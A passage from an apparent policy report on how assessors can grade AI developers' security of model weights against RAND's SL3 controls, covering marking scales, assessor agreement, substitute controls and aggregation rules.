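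Rewriting every item this way also takes a lot of work, since RAND's forty SL3 items would become 200 at five statements each. An assessor with limited time could rewrite only the loosely worded items and leave alone those that are already clear, such as the rule that at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code.

### Fixing the numbers before anyone looks at the evidence

Statement 3 settles the disagreement over sweeps only because somebody set the interval at one month. A developer that chooses the interval can pick one it already meets, and an assessor who chooses it after seeing the sweep log may be swayed by whether they want the developer to pass. It seems best for whoever commissions the grade to set every number in advance, publish them all and apply them to every developer.

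RAND's illustrative figures are reasonable defaults, and anyone who departs from them should give a reason. Where RAND offers no figure, the definition of the level can help assessors set one. For example, the red team at SL3 should "effectively simulate" the relevant attacker, and a criminal gang in the OC3 class has up to $1 million to spend on one operation. A commissioner could therefore define "significant funding" as a budget of about that size. Many developers might find this expensive, but the figure is based on the threat that SL3 addresses rather than an assessor's idea of a large budget.

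For controls that a developer has to repeat, Stevens and colleagues recommend either a fixed interval or a deadline that runs from a triggering event. Both would suit compromise assessment. The commissioner could require a check every set number of weeks and another within a set number of days after any confirmed intrusion.

Controls that rely on discretion are harder to turn into a number. For the software that restricts access to the weights, the assessor can decide in advance what the security team's certificate must contain. This might include the attacks the team considered, the reviewers' names and the largest amount of data a user could extract in a year. For that last item, one of RAND's designs limits total output to, for example, less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. The assessor would then check the certificate against the list instead of redoing the review or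 accepting it on trust.

### Agreeing on what counts as evidence

Two assessors can interpret a precisely worded control the same way and still disagree because one read the policy and the other checked whether the door was locked. Examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the system provide different evidence, so the marking scheme should specify which methods each control requires.

For example, RAND requires a second person to approve changes to sensitive code, and says it is critical that nobody can bypass that approval, whether by using a feature that forces a change through, direct access to the files, or an existing flaw. An assessor who examines the settings will see that the rule is switched on, but an engineer might admit in an interview that people sometimes force urgent fixes through. Only an attempt to submit a change without approval will show whether the system stops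 it. If the scheme does not require that test, one assessor can pass the developer on the settings while a more persistent one fails it.

The evidence should also cover a period of time. Stevens and colleagues describe organizations that do compliance work shortly before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. They also note that auditors certified the retailer Target as compliant with the payment-card standard in September 2013, two months before a massive data breach. Twelve months of sweep logs are harder to produce at the last minute than one recent sweep.

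A third rule would keep assessors from filling gaps with what they already know. When Stevens and colleagues asked two New York City officials to review problems in the tax standard, the officials rejected two of the problems because their own staff already did what the text failed to require. One official admitted it was hard to consider the text "as written and nothing else". An assessor who has worked with a developer for years may similarly credit it for good habits that no record shows.

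Stelling and colleagues made their judgments open to inspection by publishing a score for each of 780 pairings of a developer and a criterion, along with the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. An assessor of weight security could not publish everything, because details of the defenses would help an attacker, but could keep the same record privately and show it to a second assessor.

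### Marking twice and settling the differences

In double marking, two assessors judge the same controls separately and compare results only after both have finished. Stevens and colleagues worked this way on the tax standard. Each researcher logged findings alone up to an agreed point in the document before the group read one another's entries. For the other standards, they split into smaller groups and kept the same researcher in every group for consistency.

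They discarded any finding that was not unanimous, mainly to save time, and suggest that others could instead mediate or ask an outside expert to break the tie. A grader of AI developers cannot just discard disputed controls. If Assessors A and B dropped the sweeps, the example developer would have nine controls out of eleven, or 82 percent, and would gain seven points because its assessors disagreed.

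When the assessors disagree, a third person should decide the mark and write down why. Kappa or alpha should be calculated from the marks before that decision, because the decision makes the two sets identical. If agreement is low, the commissioner can rewrite the worst controls and have both assessors mark them again. Stevens and colleagues had a similar plan and would have considered repeating an audit with all six researchers if a smaller group's alpha had been too low.

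Marking everything twice roughly doubles the assessors' work, so a commissioner may prefer to have only some controls marked twice. The experts RAND interviewed gave fairly similar estimates for ordinary digital attacks, but their opinions varied widely on physical intrusion, suppliers, bribery and attacks on isolated networks. Those estimates concerned attackers rather than controls, but assessors will probably disagree most about the same subjects. Sweeps, supplier security and the insider threat program would therefore be good ones to mark twice.

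Two assessors trained at the same firm could agree on every control and still be wrong because they share a blind spot. This is a reason to choose the second assessor from a different organization, even though this may lower kappa.

### Practising on the same cases

Calibration cases are worked examples with agreed verdicts, which assessors grade before they start on a real developer. CVSS already has 29 in an official document. Wunder and colleagues took the Chrome and Acrobat flaws in their survey from that document, so the correct answers were already public, but 30 to 40 percent of participants still chose differently. About 30 percent of all participants had never read the CVSS documentation. Publishing cases does little good unless assessors are required to work through them.

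Wunder and colleagues used a better procedure for their own data. Two of them sorted 311 written comments from participants into categories. Both first sorted the same 40 comments, discussed where they differed and revised the definitions before sorting the rest. Their kappa was above 0.75 for 11 of the 21 categories, but even after this practice they agreed only moderately, with a kappa above 0.4, on another 7. The remaining three were catch-all categories for unclear statements.

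For RAND's levels, the most useful practice cases would be borderline ones, such as a developer that sweeps quarterly, a red team of six good people with a modest budget, or a supplier with strong security but no outside review. Each decision by a third assessor could be added to the collection, so that the next pair of assessors does not have to repeat the argument.

### The objection that tight wording invites box-ticking

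A developer that knows it will be graded on five statements about sweeps for hidden devices has a reason to satisfy those statements and think no further about the devices. All four experts who helped Stevens and colleagues had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line checklists, although NIST says people should not use compliance programs that way. All 148 problems in the study are ways an organization can be insecure while following a standard exactly.

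Precision can even make a rule worse. The tax standard requires agencies to check every third piece of electronic media for proper destruction, which is easy to audit. But an agency that destroys many small USB sticks and a few large drives can follow the rule without ever checking a large drive. The same standard required regular password changes, which Stevens and colleagues call obsolete because they encourage people to write their passwords down. RAND's SL2 list gives password changes every several months as an example, so an assessor who treated every "e.g." as a requirement would make them compulsory.

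However, loose wording does not prevent box-ticking. The experts saw auditors use standards full of undefined terms as checklists, and the undefined terms gave organizations more ways to pass. For example, the phrase "significant change" let organizations skip the access policy review instead of prompting them to think harder about the policy. Flaws in a tightly worded statement are at least visible to everyone, so the commissioner can correct them for all developers at once.

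The better protection is to include statements that a developer cannot satisfy with paperwork, such as finding the dummy devices or stopping an unapproved change to code. RAND's red-teaming control similarly tests the whole system, since a capable outside team will not confine itself to the list. An assessor should also be able to record, separately from the marks, that a control would probably fail against the attackers SL3 is meant to stop even though the developer satisfies every statement about it.

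## Marking a control met, unmet or partly met

The example developer satisfies four of the five determination statements about device sweeps. Under binary marking, a control is met only if every statement about it is true, so the sweeps are unmet. Under graded marking, an assessor can call them largely met. On the same evidence across all twelve controls, the developer scores 75 percent under binary marking and almost 89 percent under a common form of graded marking.

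Binary marks are easy to understand and give no credit for half-finished work. The scoring system for US defense contractors is mostly binary and gives partial credit on only a few requirements. But under binary marks, a developer that has restricted interfaces in four environments gets the same mark as one that has them in none. An assessor who finds this unfair may be tempted to mark the unfinished control as met, which would leave the gap out of the record.

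### How existing scales draw the lines

ISO (2019), the international standards body, publishes ISO/IEC 33020, a framework for measuring how well an organization can carry out a process. It confirmed the standard in January 2026. Assessors rate each attribute of a process on four marks, for which these are the usual cut-offs:

| Mark | Degree of achievement |
|---|---|
| Not achieved | Up to 15 percent |
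| Partially achieved | Above 15 and up to 50 percent |
| Largely achieved | Above 50 and up to 85 percent |
| Fully achieved | Above 85 percent |

On ISO's scale, an attribute can be "fully achieved" with almost 15 percent of it missing. That tolerance is reasonable for the general quality of a process but less so for guarding a single file. A developer that required multifactor authentication on 90 percent of the accounts that can reach its weights would get the top mark, and an attacker would look for the other 10 percent. ISO also describes three rating methods and several ways of aggregating the results, so an assessor who borrows the scale should state which method produced the marks.

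The U.S. Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, Version 2.1* (2022), known as C2M2, uses four similar marks but doesn't define them by percentages. Organizations use it to evaluate themselves, often in a one-day workshop. A practice is "fully implemented" if it is complete, "largely implemented" if it is complete but has a recognized opportunity for improvement, "partially implemented" if it is incomplete, and "not implemented" if it is absent. The model has 356 practices in ten domains, such as access management and third-party risk. An organization gets a separate maturity level from 0 to 3 in each domain. To reach a level in a domain, it must have fully or largely implemented every practice in that domain at that level and below.

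C2M2 records four marks, but when it sets a level it counts "fully" and "largely" implemented as a pass and the other two as a fail. A sample report in the U.S. Department of Energy's *C2M2 Self-Evaluation Guide* includes a domain with 24 practices, of which 3 are fully implemented, 12 largely, 7 partially and 2 not at all. Fifteen of the 24 pass, but the organization does not reach level 3 in that domain, and a single partially implemented practice would have been enough to keep it from that level.

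The line between "partially" and "largely" implemented matters because only "largely" is a pass. The guide recommends asking how many actions remain before the practice is complete, and marking it "largely" if only one remains or the remaining actions are minor. This works badly when the one remaining action is big. Restricting the interfaces in the example developer's research environment is arguably one action, but it could take months and change how every researcher works. The control would be "largely implemented" under this rule of thumb, but "partially implemented" under C2M2's definition because it is incomplete.

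HITRUST, a US organization whose security certification began in health care, asks its assessors to score each requirement on five maturity levels: policy, procedure, implemented, measured and managed. The score is a weighted sum of the five, with the most weight on implementation. A company can therefore earn some credit for a written policy and procedure before it does what they describe. In C2M2, by contrast, an organization can reach level 1 with informal, undocumented practices. Level 2 requires documented procedures, and level 3 adds policies and assigned responsibilities.

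The Zero Trust Maturity Model from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, is the scale most directly relevant to weight security, because RAND includes the model's stages in its lists for SL1 to SL4. Zero trust means checking every request for access, including those from inside the company's own network. CISA describes four stages (traditional, initial, advanced and optimal) in each of five areas: identity, devices, networks, applications and data.

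When a security level requires a particular stage, the assessor can mark the control met or unmet. However, a developer might be at the advanced stage for identity and only the initial stage for devices. Grading by the developer's lowest stage seems safer, since an attacker who controls an employee's laptop can often use that employee's valid login.

### Three things a partial mark can mean

All of these scales can hide what is missing. A partly met control may cover only some of the systems, work only some of the time, or be documented but not implemented.

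The example developer's restricted interfaces provide only partial coverage because they leave out the research environment, where a thief can still copy the weights. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that when two parts of an organization give different answers about a practice, a compromise answer can be less accurate, and it suggests evaluating the two parts separately. An assessor of weight security could likewise mark the interfaces met in four environments and unmet in research.

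Other controls work intermittently. Suppose an alarm on the weight servers is out of service one day in five, at random. An attacker who tries once has an 80 percent chance of meeting a working alarm, but one who tries on five separate days has about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of trying at least once while the alarm is out. The attacker still risks discovery on the other days, so an unreliable alarm is better than none. Quarterly sweeps are also intermittent, since a planted device goes unnoticed between them.

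A control that has been written down but not carried out doesn't protect anything yet. If the example developer has written a procedure for screening staff every six months and scheduled the first round for January, the screening will not catch anyone until then. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Energy tells C2M2 participants to ignore work that is planned or in progress and mark only what is in place on the day of the workshop. They can record planned work in a notes field. They should also ignore a disaster recovery plan that is too out of date to use.

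Controls with the same partial score can give different amounts of protection. Suppose an assessor gave 0.5 to each of three controls: an interface restriction that covers half the environments, an alarm that works half the time, and a finished screening procedure that nobody has started to follow. The screening procedure gives no protection, and the value of the interface restriction depends on which environments it leaves out. Improvements would not be comparable either. Sweeping for planted devices twice as often roughly halves the time one stays in place, whereas extending an interface restriction from three environments to four may barely slow a thief who can still use the fifth.

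It is more informative to record the three kinds of shortfall separately. For the example developer's gaps, the record might look like this:

| Control | Systems or people covered | Operation over time | Parts not yet operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interfaces | Four of five environments; research left out | Continuous in those four | None in those four |
| Insider threat program | All employees, for the parts in place | No repeated screening yet | Screening, and warnings about consequences |
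| Sweeps for unauthorized devices | All listed premises | Quarterly, against an example of monthly | None |

The insider threat program combines four requirements, so the assessor could also mark each one separately, two as met and two as unmet. The assessor then would not have to decide how much credit a half-built program should get.

### Describing each mark in advance

Graded marks leave assessors more room to disagree than binary ones do. One remedy is to describe beforehand what earns each mark. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, do this for 62 controls, each scored from 0 to 3. Their scale for the encryption of model weights is:

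- 0: plaintext, meaning no encryption
- 1: ad hoc encryption
- 2: encryption only at rest, meaning in storage
- 3: end-to-end encryption, with the keys in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that stores them)

An assessor can check most of this scale by looking at how the developer stores its weights and keys, which is clearly better than judging whether encryption is "largely" in place. But a developer with end-to-end encryption that keeps its keys in ordinary software falls between 2 and 3. If the weights are fully encrypted in four environments and in plaintext in a fifth, the assessor could defend a 3 or a 0, depending on whether the score describes the usual practice or the weakest copy. Encryption also gives little protection against a researcher whose tools decrypt the weights for legitimate work, so a 3 on this scale would not make up for unrestricted interfaces.

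Nobody has yet shown that assessors agree on the encryption scale. Huang and colleagues tested their method on five open-source AI projects, but only on the 15 controls for which a public code repository could hold evidence, which excluded weight encryption. A second assessor rescored two of the projects, producing 30 pairs of scores. The scores matched in 60 percent of the pairs and were within one step of each other in 96.7 percent. Cohen's kappa was 0.41 when every disagreement counted equally and 0.73 when larger disagreements counted much more heavily.

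The assessors disagreed mostly where a project's documents described a practice but no file showed that the project enforced it. For example, one assessor gave 0 and the other 2 for vulnerability scanning in KServe, a tool for running AI models on servers. Such controls seem hard to place on a scale even when each step has a description, which is another reason to record them separately.

The published scores also allow a comparison with binary marking. If 2 and 3 count as met and 0 and 1 as unmet, the two assessors agree on 25 of the 30 pairs instead of 18, and kappa rises to 0.63. This very small trial suggests that binary marks are easier to reproduce, although the result depends on which scores count as met. If only a 3 counts, the assessors agree on 29 pairs, mainly because almost nothing passes.

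Huang and colleagues also used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check the rules that turn scores into results. It found no case in which strengthening a control made an attack look easier. This does not show that an assessor who gives a 2 has chosen the right score.

### The example developer's graded score

The ISO/IEC 33020 cut-offs can be used to mark each of the example developer's three gaps. The restricted interfaces cover four of five environments, or 80 percent, so they are largely achieved. The insider threat program has two of its four parts, or 50 percent, which is the upper limit of the "partially achieved" band. The sweeps satisfy four of five determination statements, or 80 percent, so they are also largely achieved.

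To turn the marks into a total, an assessor might score the four marks 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The nine controls that the developer fully meets contribute 9 points, and the gaps contribute the rest:

9 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 10.67

10.67 / 12 = 88.9 percent

Other ways of handling the same three gaps give different totals:

| Scoring method | Interfaces | Insider program | Sweeps | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
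| Binary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 (75 percent) |
| Four marks scored in thirds | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 10.67 (88.9 percent) |
| Same marks, with "largely" as a pass, as in C2M2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 (91.7 percent) |
| Raw proportions | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11.1 (92.5 percent) |

The C2M2 rule gives the research gap full credit. This may suit an energy company planning its own improvements, but in an SL3 grade it would hide that researchers can copy the weights.

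The proportions depend on what the assessor counts. If half of the people with access to the weights work in research, the restricted interfaces cover 80 percent of the environments but only 50 percent of the people. Counting people instead of environments would lower the mark from "largely" to "partially" and the total, scored in thirds, to 86.1 percent.

### Whether the marks can be added up

The best argument for graded marks is that they show progress. If the developer extended its restricted interfaces from two environments to four over a year, the control would move from "partially" to "largely", while a binary mark would stay at "unmet". Huang and colleagues tested whether real engineering work would change their scores by adding two controls to copies of KServe and vLLM, another tool for running AI models. The score for one control, an automatically generated list of each project's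 software components, rose from 0 to 2 in both projects, but an assessor who accepted only a 3 would have recorded no change.

Graded marks also reduce the effect of a single disagreement. Assessor A marked the quarterly sweeps unmet and Assessor B marked them met, a difference of 8.3 percentage points in the binary score. If A instead marks them "largely" and B "fully", the graded scores are 88.9 and 91.7 percent, only 2.8 points apart. C2M2 would support Assessor B's mark, since the U.S. Department of Energy says users should not treat the examples in a practice as a minimum baseline.

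The main technical objection is that the marks are ordinal, meaning that their order is known but the distances between them are not. Assessors derive the capability levels in ISO/IEC 33020 from these marks, and ISO (2015) describes those levels as ordinal too. Scoring the marks in thirds treats the step from "not" to "partially" as equal to the step from "largely" to "fully", which the definitions don't support.

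The number of points given for a "largely met" control can decide which of two developers scores higher. Suppose Developer X has largely met each of three controls, while Developer Y has fully met two and has nothing in place for the third. If "largely met" earns two-thirds of a point, both score 2 out of 3. If it earns 0.5, X scores 1.5 and Y is ahead. If it earns 0.9, X scores 2.7 and is well ahead. All three values keep the marks in the same order, so the ranking comes from the assessor's choice of value and not from evidence about the developers.

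Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their method, calling their summed index a heuristic and relying mainly on how many attack techniques fall at each level of feasibility. An assessor could similarly report that the example developer fully meets nine controls, largely meets two and partially meets one, and describe each gap. This is a line longer than a percentage, but no one has to choose a numerical value for "largely met".

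Even if the distances between marks were known, a total could still mislead about security, because a partly closed route to the weights may be as useful to a thief as an open one. Huang and colleagues recalculated their results as if each project had raised a set of up to eight controls to the top score. The summed index improved by between 7 and 18 percent across the five projects, but in every project at least one attack technique stayed at the highest level of feasibility. In KServe, the number of techniques at that level stayed at 19 of 54. These results show how a total can improve while the easiest attacks remain as easy as before. They are not evidence about real attackers, because they follow from Huang and colleagues' own rules, under which a missing core defense leaves an attack fully feasible.

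Binary marks seem better for deciding whether a developer has reached SL3, with only "fully" counting as met. C2M2 can use a looser threshold because organizations choose their own targets, and the U.S. Department of Energy says that reaching the highest level in every domain may not be worth the cost. A developer cannot choose its target within SL3 in the same way, because SL3 is defined partly by the attackers it should stop. Graded marks are still useful to the developer's managers and to an assessor who returns a year later.

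A graded total can be a poor guide even for managers deciding what to fix next. The example developer would gain 2.8 percentage points by either restricting the research interfaces or sweeping every month. Monthly sweeps are much cheaper, so a manager trying to raise the score would probably start there and leave the researchers able to copy the weights.

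## Accepting a substitute for a listed control

The example developer could answer the complaint about its quarterly sweeps for hidden devices by installing equipment that watches for them around the clock. It would ask the assessor to accept this in place of monthly sweeps, and the assessor would need a way to decide whether the equipment does the same job.

RAND allows for developers achieving "similar goals in a slightly different way", but it does not explain how to judge whether a substitute is equivalent. Its closest thing to a worked example is its rule on how staff may access the weights.

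### Three interfaces with one purpose

Under RAND's SL3 rule on restricted interfaces, even authorized users should have no direct read access to any copy of the weights. RAND then offers three designs:

- Staff can call only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse.
- Staff can run any code on the server that holds the weights, but the server releases very little data.
- Staff can run any code and see unlimited output on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices.

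Certifying a function takes some care, because even a function that returns one weight at a time lets an engineer extract the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

The isolated network gives engineers the direct access that the rule seems to forbid. RAND accepts this design, assuming that people cannot carry much out of the room in their memory or on paper. The rule must therefore be meant to keep the full weights from leaving, and an assessor could judge any fourth design by whether it does that.

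The three designs do not necessarily give equal protection. RAND's example of the limited-output design is a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. That is 0.35 percent of a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month and capping the number of accounts, for example at 50. Together, those accounts could release 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of the same model. RAND warns that a thief might want only a compressed copy with four bits per weight. If the developer stores its weights at 16 bits, that copy would be 250 gigabytes, and 50 accounts could release it in five months. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an attacker could take over their accounts. The assessor should redo this arithmetic for the developer's own model and limits, even when the design comes from RAND's list.

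The example developer could use the isolated network to close its gap in the research environment. Because RAND lists the design, the developer would not have to argue that it is equivalent. RAND calls this approach promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but more expensive and harder to scale.

### How the payment-card industry judges substitutes

Some of the most detailed tests for substitutes are in *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2024), the current edition of the payment-card standard from the industry council PCI SSC. An organization that doesn't meet a requirement as written can use either a compensating control or what the council calls the customized approach.

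A compensating control is for an organization that cannot meet a requirement because of a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint. In its slide deck *All About INFI*, PCI SSC rules out two common excuses, customer convenience and poor planning.

PCI SSC requires the substitute to match the intent and rigor of the original and to provide a similar level of defense. The substitute must also address any extra risk from not meeting the requirement and go "above and beyond" what the standard already requires. For example, an organization that sends administrators' passwords over its network unencrypted cannot offer its complex passwords and account lockouts as compensation. The standard already requires those, and neither stops someone from reading a password in transit. An organization waiting for a vendor to fix a software flaw might compensate by isolating the affected machine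 on the network, restricting which devices can reach it and monitoring the traffic going to it.

A compensating control also cannot make up for a task the organization missed in the past, so the example developer could not use one today to cover any sweeps it skipped two quarters ago.

The organization fills in a worksheet covering the constraint, the substitute, the objective of the original control, any added risk, how it tested the substitute, and how it will keep the substitute working. The assessor reviews the substitute every year and records the result in the assessment report.

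The customized approach is for organizations that could meet the requirement but prefer another method. PCI SSC has written an objective for most requirements, and the organization must show that its own control meets the objective at least as well as the standard method would. The organization analyzes the risk, tests the control and collects evidence that it works. The assessor then designs separate tests, because the standard can't include tests for a control the organization designed itself. Organizations cannot customize requirements that have no objective, and organizations that assess themselves cannot use the customized approach at all.

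In guidance announced in June 2026, PCI SSC stressed that an assessor who helps design or implement a control may not assess it, whichever option the organization uses. The council also expects the documentation alone to show how the control meets its objective.

For weight security, it seems better not to require developers to show that they couldn't use the listed control. A missing control helps a thief just as much whether the building made it impossible or the developer disliked it, and RAND does not ask for a reason. The assessor should still record the developer's reason, because a substitute chosen mainly for its low price deserves a closer look.

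### Who approves a substitute elsewhere

NIST SP 800-53B, which sets baselines of controls for US federal systems, also allows an agency to replace a baseline control with a compensating control. The agency should choose the substitute from the SP 800-53 catalog if the catalog has a suitable one. It must explain why it could not use the baseline control and how the substitute gives equivalent protection, and must assess and accept the remaining risk. The official who authorizes the system reviews that reasoning, so the decision stays within the government.

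A US defense contractor that wants to substitute another security measure for one required by NIST SP 800-171 must ask the contracting officer in writing. A representative of the Pentagon's chief information officer then decides whether the substitute is "equally effective". The contractor can reuse an approval on later contracts by providing a copy.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that AI developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its final Safety and Security chapter, from July 2025, requires each signatory to define a security goal by naming the attackers its measures should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code lists security measures grouped by objective. A signatory that departs from a listed measure, for example because of how its organization or infrastructure works, must adopt an alternative that achieves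 the same objective.

The wording of a developer's own commitment can also affect what counts as a substitute. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a template for developers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and is based mainly on the Code's third draft. A developer using the template commits to the "RAND SL3 security goal" before developing a model that can carry out state-grade cyberattacks on its own, and to "RAND SL3 standards" before developing one that gives expert help with chemical or biological weapons. METR probably means the same thing by both phrases, but a developer could meet a goal by any effective means, while "standards" suggests the list of controls, which RAND says is not a standard.

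If a developer committed only to the goal, its controls would be hard to grade individually, because it could argue that everything else it does makes any gap harmless. The EU and the payment-card council avoid this problem by attaching an objective to each measure or requirement, and an assessor of weight security could do the same.

### A test for weight controls

These rules suggest five steps for judging a substitute, with the cheapest ones first:

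1. Write down the purpose of the missing control and the attack vectors it addresses.
2. Check that the substitute acts on the same vectors, against the attackers that define the level.
3. Check that the level, or a lower one, does not already require the substitute.
4. Test the substitute, using the performance of the original control as the yardstick.
5. Set an expiry date, and name any changes that would end the approval sooner.

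Identifying each control's purpose takes some work because RAND does not state which of its 38 attack vectors each control addresses. Whoever commissions the grade should write down these purposes before any developer proposes a substitute. Otherwise, a developer could describe the missing control's purpose in whatever way best suits the replacement.

The third step prevents a developer from getting credit twice for one measure. But excluding every control in RAND's lists would be too strict, because a control that RAND introduces at SL4 is a natural candidate to replace a missing SL3 control.

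The developer should have to provide evidence for the substitute, and someone outside the company should decide whether to accept it. The assessor can decide unless they helped design the substitute. If two assessors disagree, the person who settles their other disagreements can settle this one.

Having the approval expire after a year would match the payment-card practice. The approval should also end if the developer moves its weights to rooms the substitute doesn't cover, or if someone demonstrates a way around the substitute.

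### Monitoring in place of monthly sweeps

The example developer might first propose software that spots unknown devices on its network. This fails the third step, because RAND's SL2 list already requires all network devices to be visible and trackable, and SL3 adds constant monitoring of the inventory. The software would also miss a hidden microphone or a device with its own radio link, because neither needs the company's network. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

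A stronger proposal would combine radio sensors in every room the developer currently sweeps, electronics detectors at the doors, and the existing quarterly sweeps. RAND doesn't ban phones and other unauthorized devices until SL4, where it mentions technology for monitoring such bans, so the sensors and detectors go beyond SL3. The assessor's record could look like this:

| Step | Entry for the example developer |
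|---|---|
| Purpose and vectors | Find devices that someone has planted near the weights or in the offices; addresses planted portable devices and eavesdropping |
| Same vectors | Yes: sensors find devices that transmit, and door detectors stop those that only record |
| Already required | Not at SL3 or below |
| Test | The assessor's staff try to bring in and hide twelve dummy devices, eight of which never transmit |
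| Expiry | Twelve months, or sooner if the developer adds rooms without sensors and detectors |

To set a pass mark for the test, the assessor can compare how long a planted device would stay in place. If the sweeps find every device, the average is about 15 days with monthly sweeps and 45 days with quarterly ones. Suppose the new equipment finds a share *p* of planted devices within a day, and the rest wait for the next quarterly sweep. It matches monthly sweeps when:

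*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 45 = 15

This gives *p* = 30/44, or about 68 percent. The average is a weak standard, though, because a criminal gang would choose the device the equipment is most likely to miss, so eight of the twelve dummies in the test are silent. If the equipment caught only 68 percent of silent devices, its chance of catching all eight would be less than 5 percent (0.68⁸ ≈ 0.046, assuming that each attempt is independent). A developer whose equipment finds or stops all twelve within a day has good evidence that the equipment does at least as well as monthly sweeps on average.

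But an occasional device that gets past the equipment could stay for three months, instead of one month under monthly sweeps. An assessor who cares most about the longest possible stay could reasonably reject the substitute, though that may be too strict, since nobody expects a monthly sweep to find every device either.

If the equipment passes, the assessor can mark the sweeps as met. The example developer then meets ten of the twelve controls, or 83 percent. Assessor B gave the same score by reading "routinely" generously enough to accept quarterly sweeps, but the new score is based on a test.

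The developer could also install the equipment only in its data centers and sweep its offices every month. PCI SSC lets organizations mix methods this way for a single requirement if they document each one separately.

### Network defense in place of an insider program

A developer might leave its insider threat program unfinished and spend the money on better firewalls, closer inspection of network traffic and faster software updates. All of these could improve its security, but the insider program is meant to make it less likely that someone with legitimate access steals the weights or helps a thief. Attackers may bribe or extort an employee, or plant a candidate in a job. A bribed researcher uses their own account on an approved computer, so a better firewall does little to stop them.

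The proposal fails the second step, so the assessor does not need to test the firewalls. This is consistent with RAND's view that investing against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

Some network defenses do stop insiders, as the developer might point out. If the servers holding the weights can release only a few gigabytes a year, a dishonest researcher cannot send the model out over the network. But RAND already includes limits of this kind among its SL3 interface designs, so counting them again would fail the third step. The example developer also lacks those interfaces in its research environment, where an insider has the easiest access to the weights.

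Parts of the program also depend on people noticing things that network equipment can't detect. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of stealing data. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behavior, or a change in behavior, before the arrest.

The developer would do better to borrow from SL4, where RAND recommends a program comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program for people with direct access to the weights, including some monitoring of employees. Such a program acts on the same vectors and goes beyond SL3, so it could plausibly replace the missing six-monthly screening. The other missing part, telling employees about the consequences of a breach, hardly needs a substitute, since RAND suggests having employees sign a statement, which would take very little effort. Until the developer supplies both missing parts, the insider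 program remains unmet and the total stays at ten.

### Letting a developer write its own standard

The strongest reason to refuse substitutes is that the developer knows its systems far better than the assessor does. It can propose a replacement that suits its budget, design a test the replacement will pass, and describe the result in terms that are hard for outsiders to challenge. If the assessor accepts enough of these replacements, the SL3 grade will be based on the developer's own list of controls.

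A substitute can change a control a great deal even when its designers are open about it. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues adapt US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. In their version, the developer's chief security officer or a site security manager accredits the facility, and a company-run vetting program replaces government security clearances. They call this program the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of the government's, but they list whether private vetting is enough for SL5 as an open question. A developer could therefore follow the draft exactly without anyone knowing whether the substitute is equivalent.

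A fixed list of controls becomes outdated. RAND expected its advice on AI-specific defenses to change rapidly after 2024. Its experts overwhelmingly favored confidential computing, which protects data inside special hardware while a computer processes it. The technology was not ready for production in mid-2024, so RAND added it to the SL4 list with the condition "when available". Thiergart and colleagues likewise say that new evidence "may change the requirements" of their draft. An assessor who refused all substitutes could mark a developer down for replacing a 2024 control with something better.

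The list's age is a good reason to accept substitutes, but not to let developers judge their own. If the commissioner sets the purpose of each control in advance and an outsider decides whether a substitute meets it, the developer can choose only how to meet that purpose. The commissioner could also publish each accepted substitute in general terms, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Other developers could then propose the same substitute, and one that works well at several companies could be added to the list.

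This depends on writing the purposes at the right level of detail. If the purpose of the insider program is "protect the weights", almost any security measure would qualify as a substitute, while "screen staff every six months" would rule out every alternative. "Reduce the chance that someone with legitimate access steals the weights or helps a thief" seems about right, although two commissioners would probably word it differently.

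Even well-chosen substitutes make grades harder to compare. A developer that meets ten controls as written and one that meets two as written and eight by substitution would both score ten out of twelve, but the second score depends much more on the assessor's judgment. The assessor should mark each substitute so that readers can see how much of the score depends on those judgments.

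## Passing on the weakest control or on a total score

After marking every control, an assessor still needs a rule for turning the marks into a security level. The example developer meets everything in SL1 and SL2 and nine of its twelve SL3 controls. It is at SL2 if SL3 requires every control, but at SL3 if three-quarters of them are enough.

### The two rules written out

Give each control a mark *x*, which is 1 if the developer meets the control and 0 if it doesn't. Under a weakest-link rule, a developer reaches a level when:

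min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = 1

The list covers all *n* controls that the level requires, including those from lower levels. A single 0 makes the minimum 0, so the developer misses the level.

Under an aggregate score, each control also has a weight *w*, and the developer reaches the level when its share of the total weight is at least some threshold *T*:

(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) ≥ *T*

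If all the weights are equal, this share is the percentage of controls met. If *T* is 100 percent and every control has some weight, the aggregate score gives the same result as the weakest-link rule. Choosing between them therefore means deciding how much failure to allow and in which controls.

An assessor can also apply a weakest-link rule to areas, such as physical security and personnel, instead of single controls. Each area gets a level, and the lowest one becomes the overall level. This is no more lenient if an area must have all of its controls to reach a level, because one missing control still lowers the overall level. But the assessor has a record of which areas fell short.

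### Why strength in one place may not help in another

RAND's main argument for a weakest-link rule is that different attack vectors "can often act as independent paths toward reaching the weights". RAND says extra investment against unauthorized code "does not compensate for gaps" in defenses against physical intrusion or human intelligence.

RAND's argument is about kinds of attack, and it does not show that every listed control is indispensable. A developer without SL3's risk register has a worse overview of its problems, but the missing register does not give a thief a way in. The argument therefore supports grading a developer by the kind of attack it defends against worst much better than it supports grading by the weakest of all forty SL3 items.

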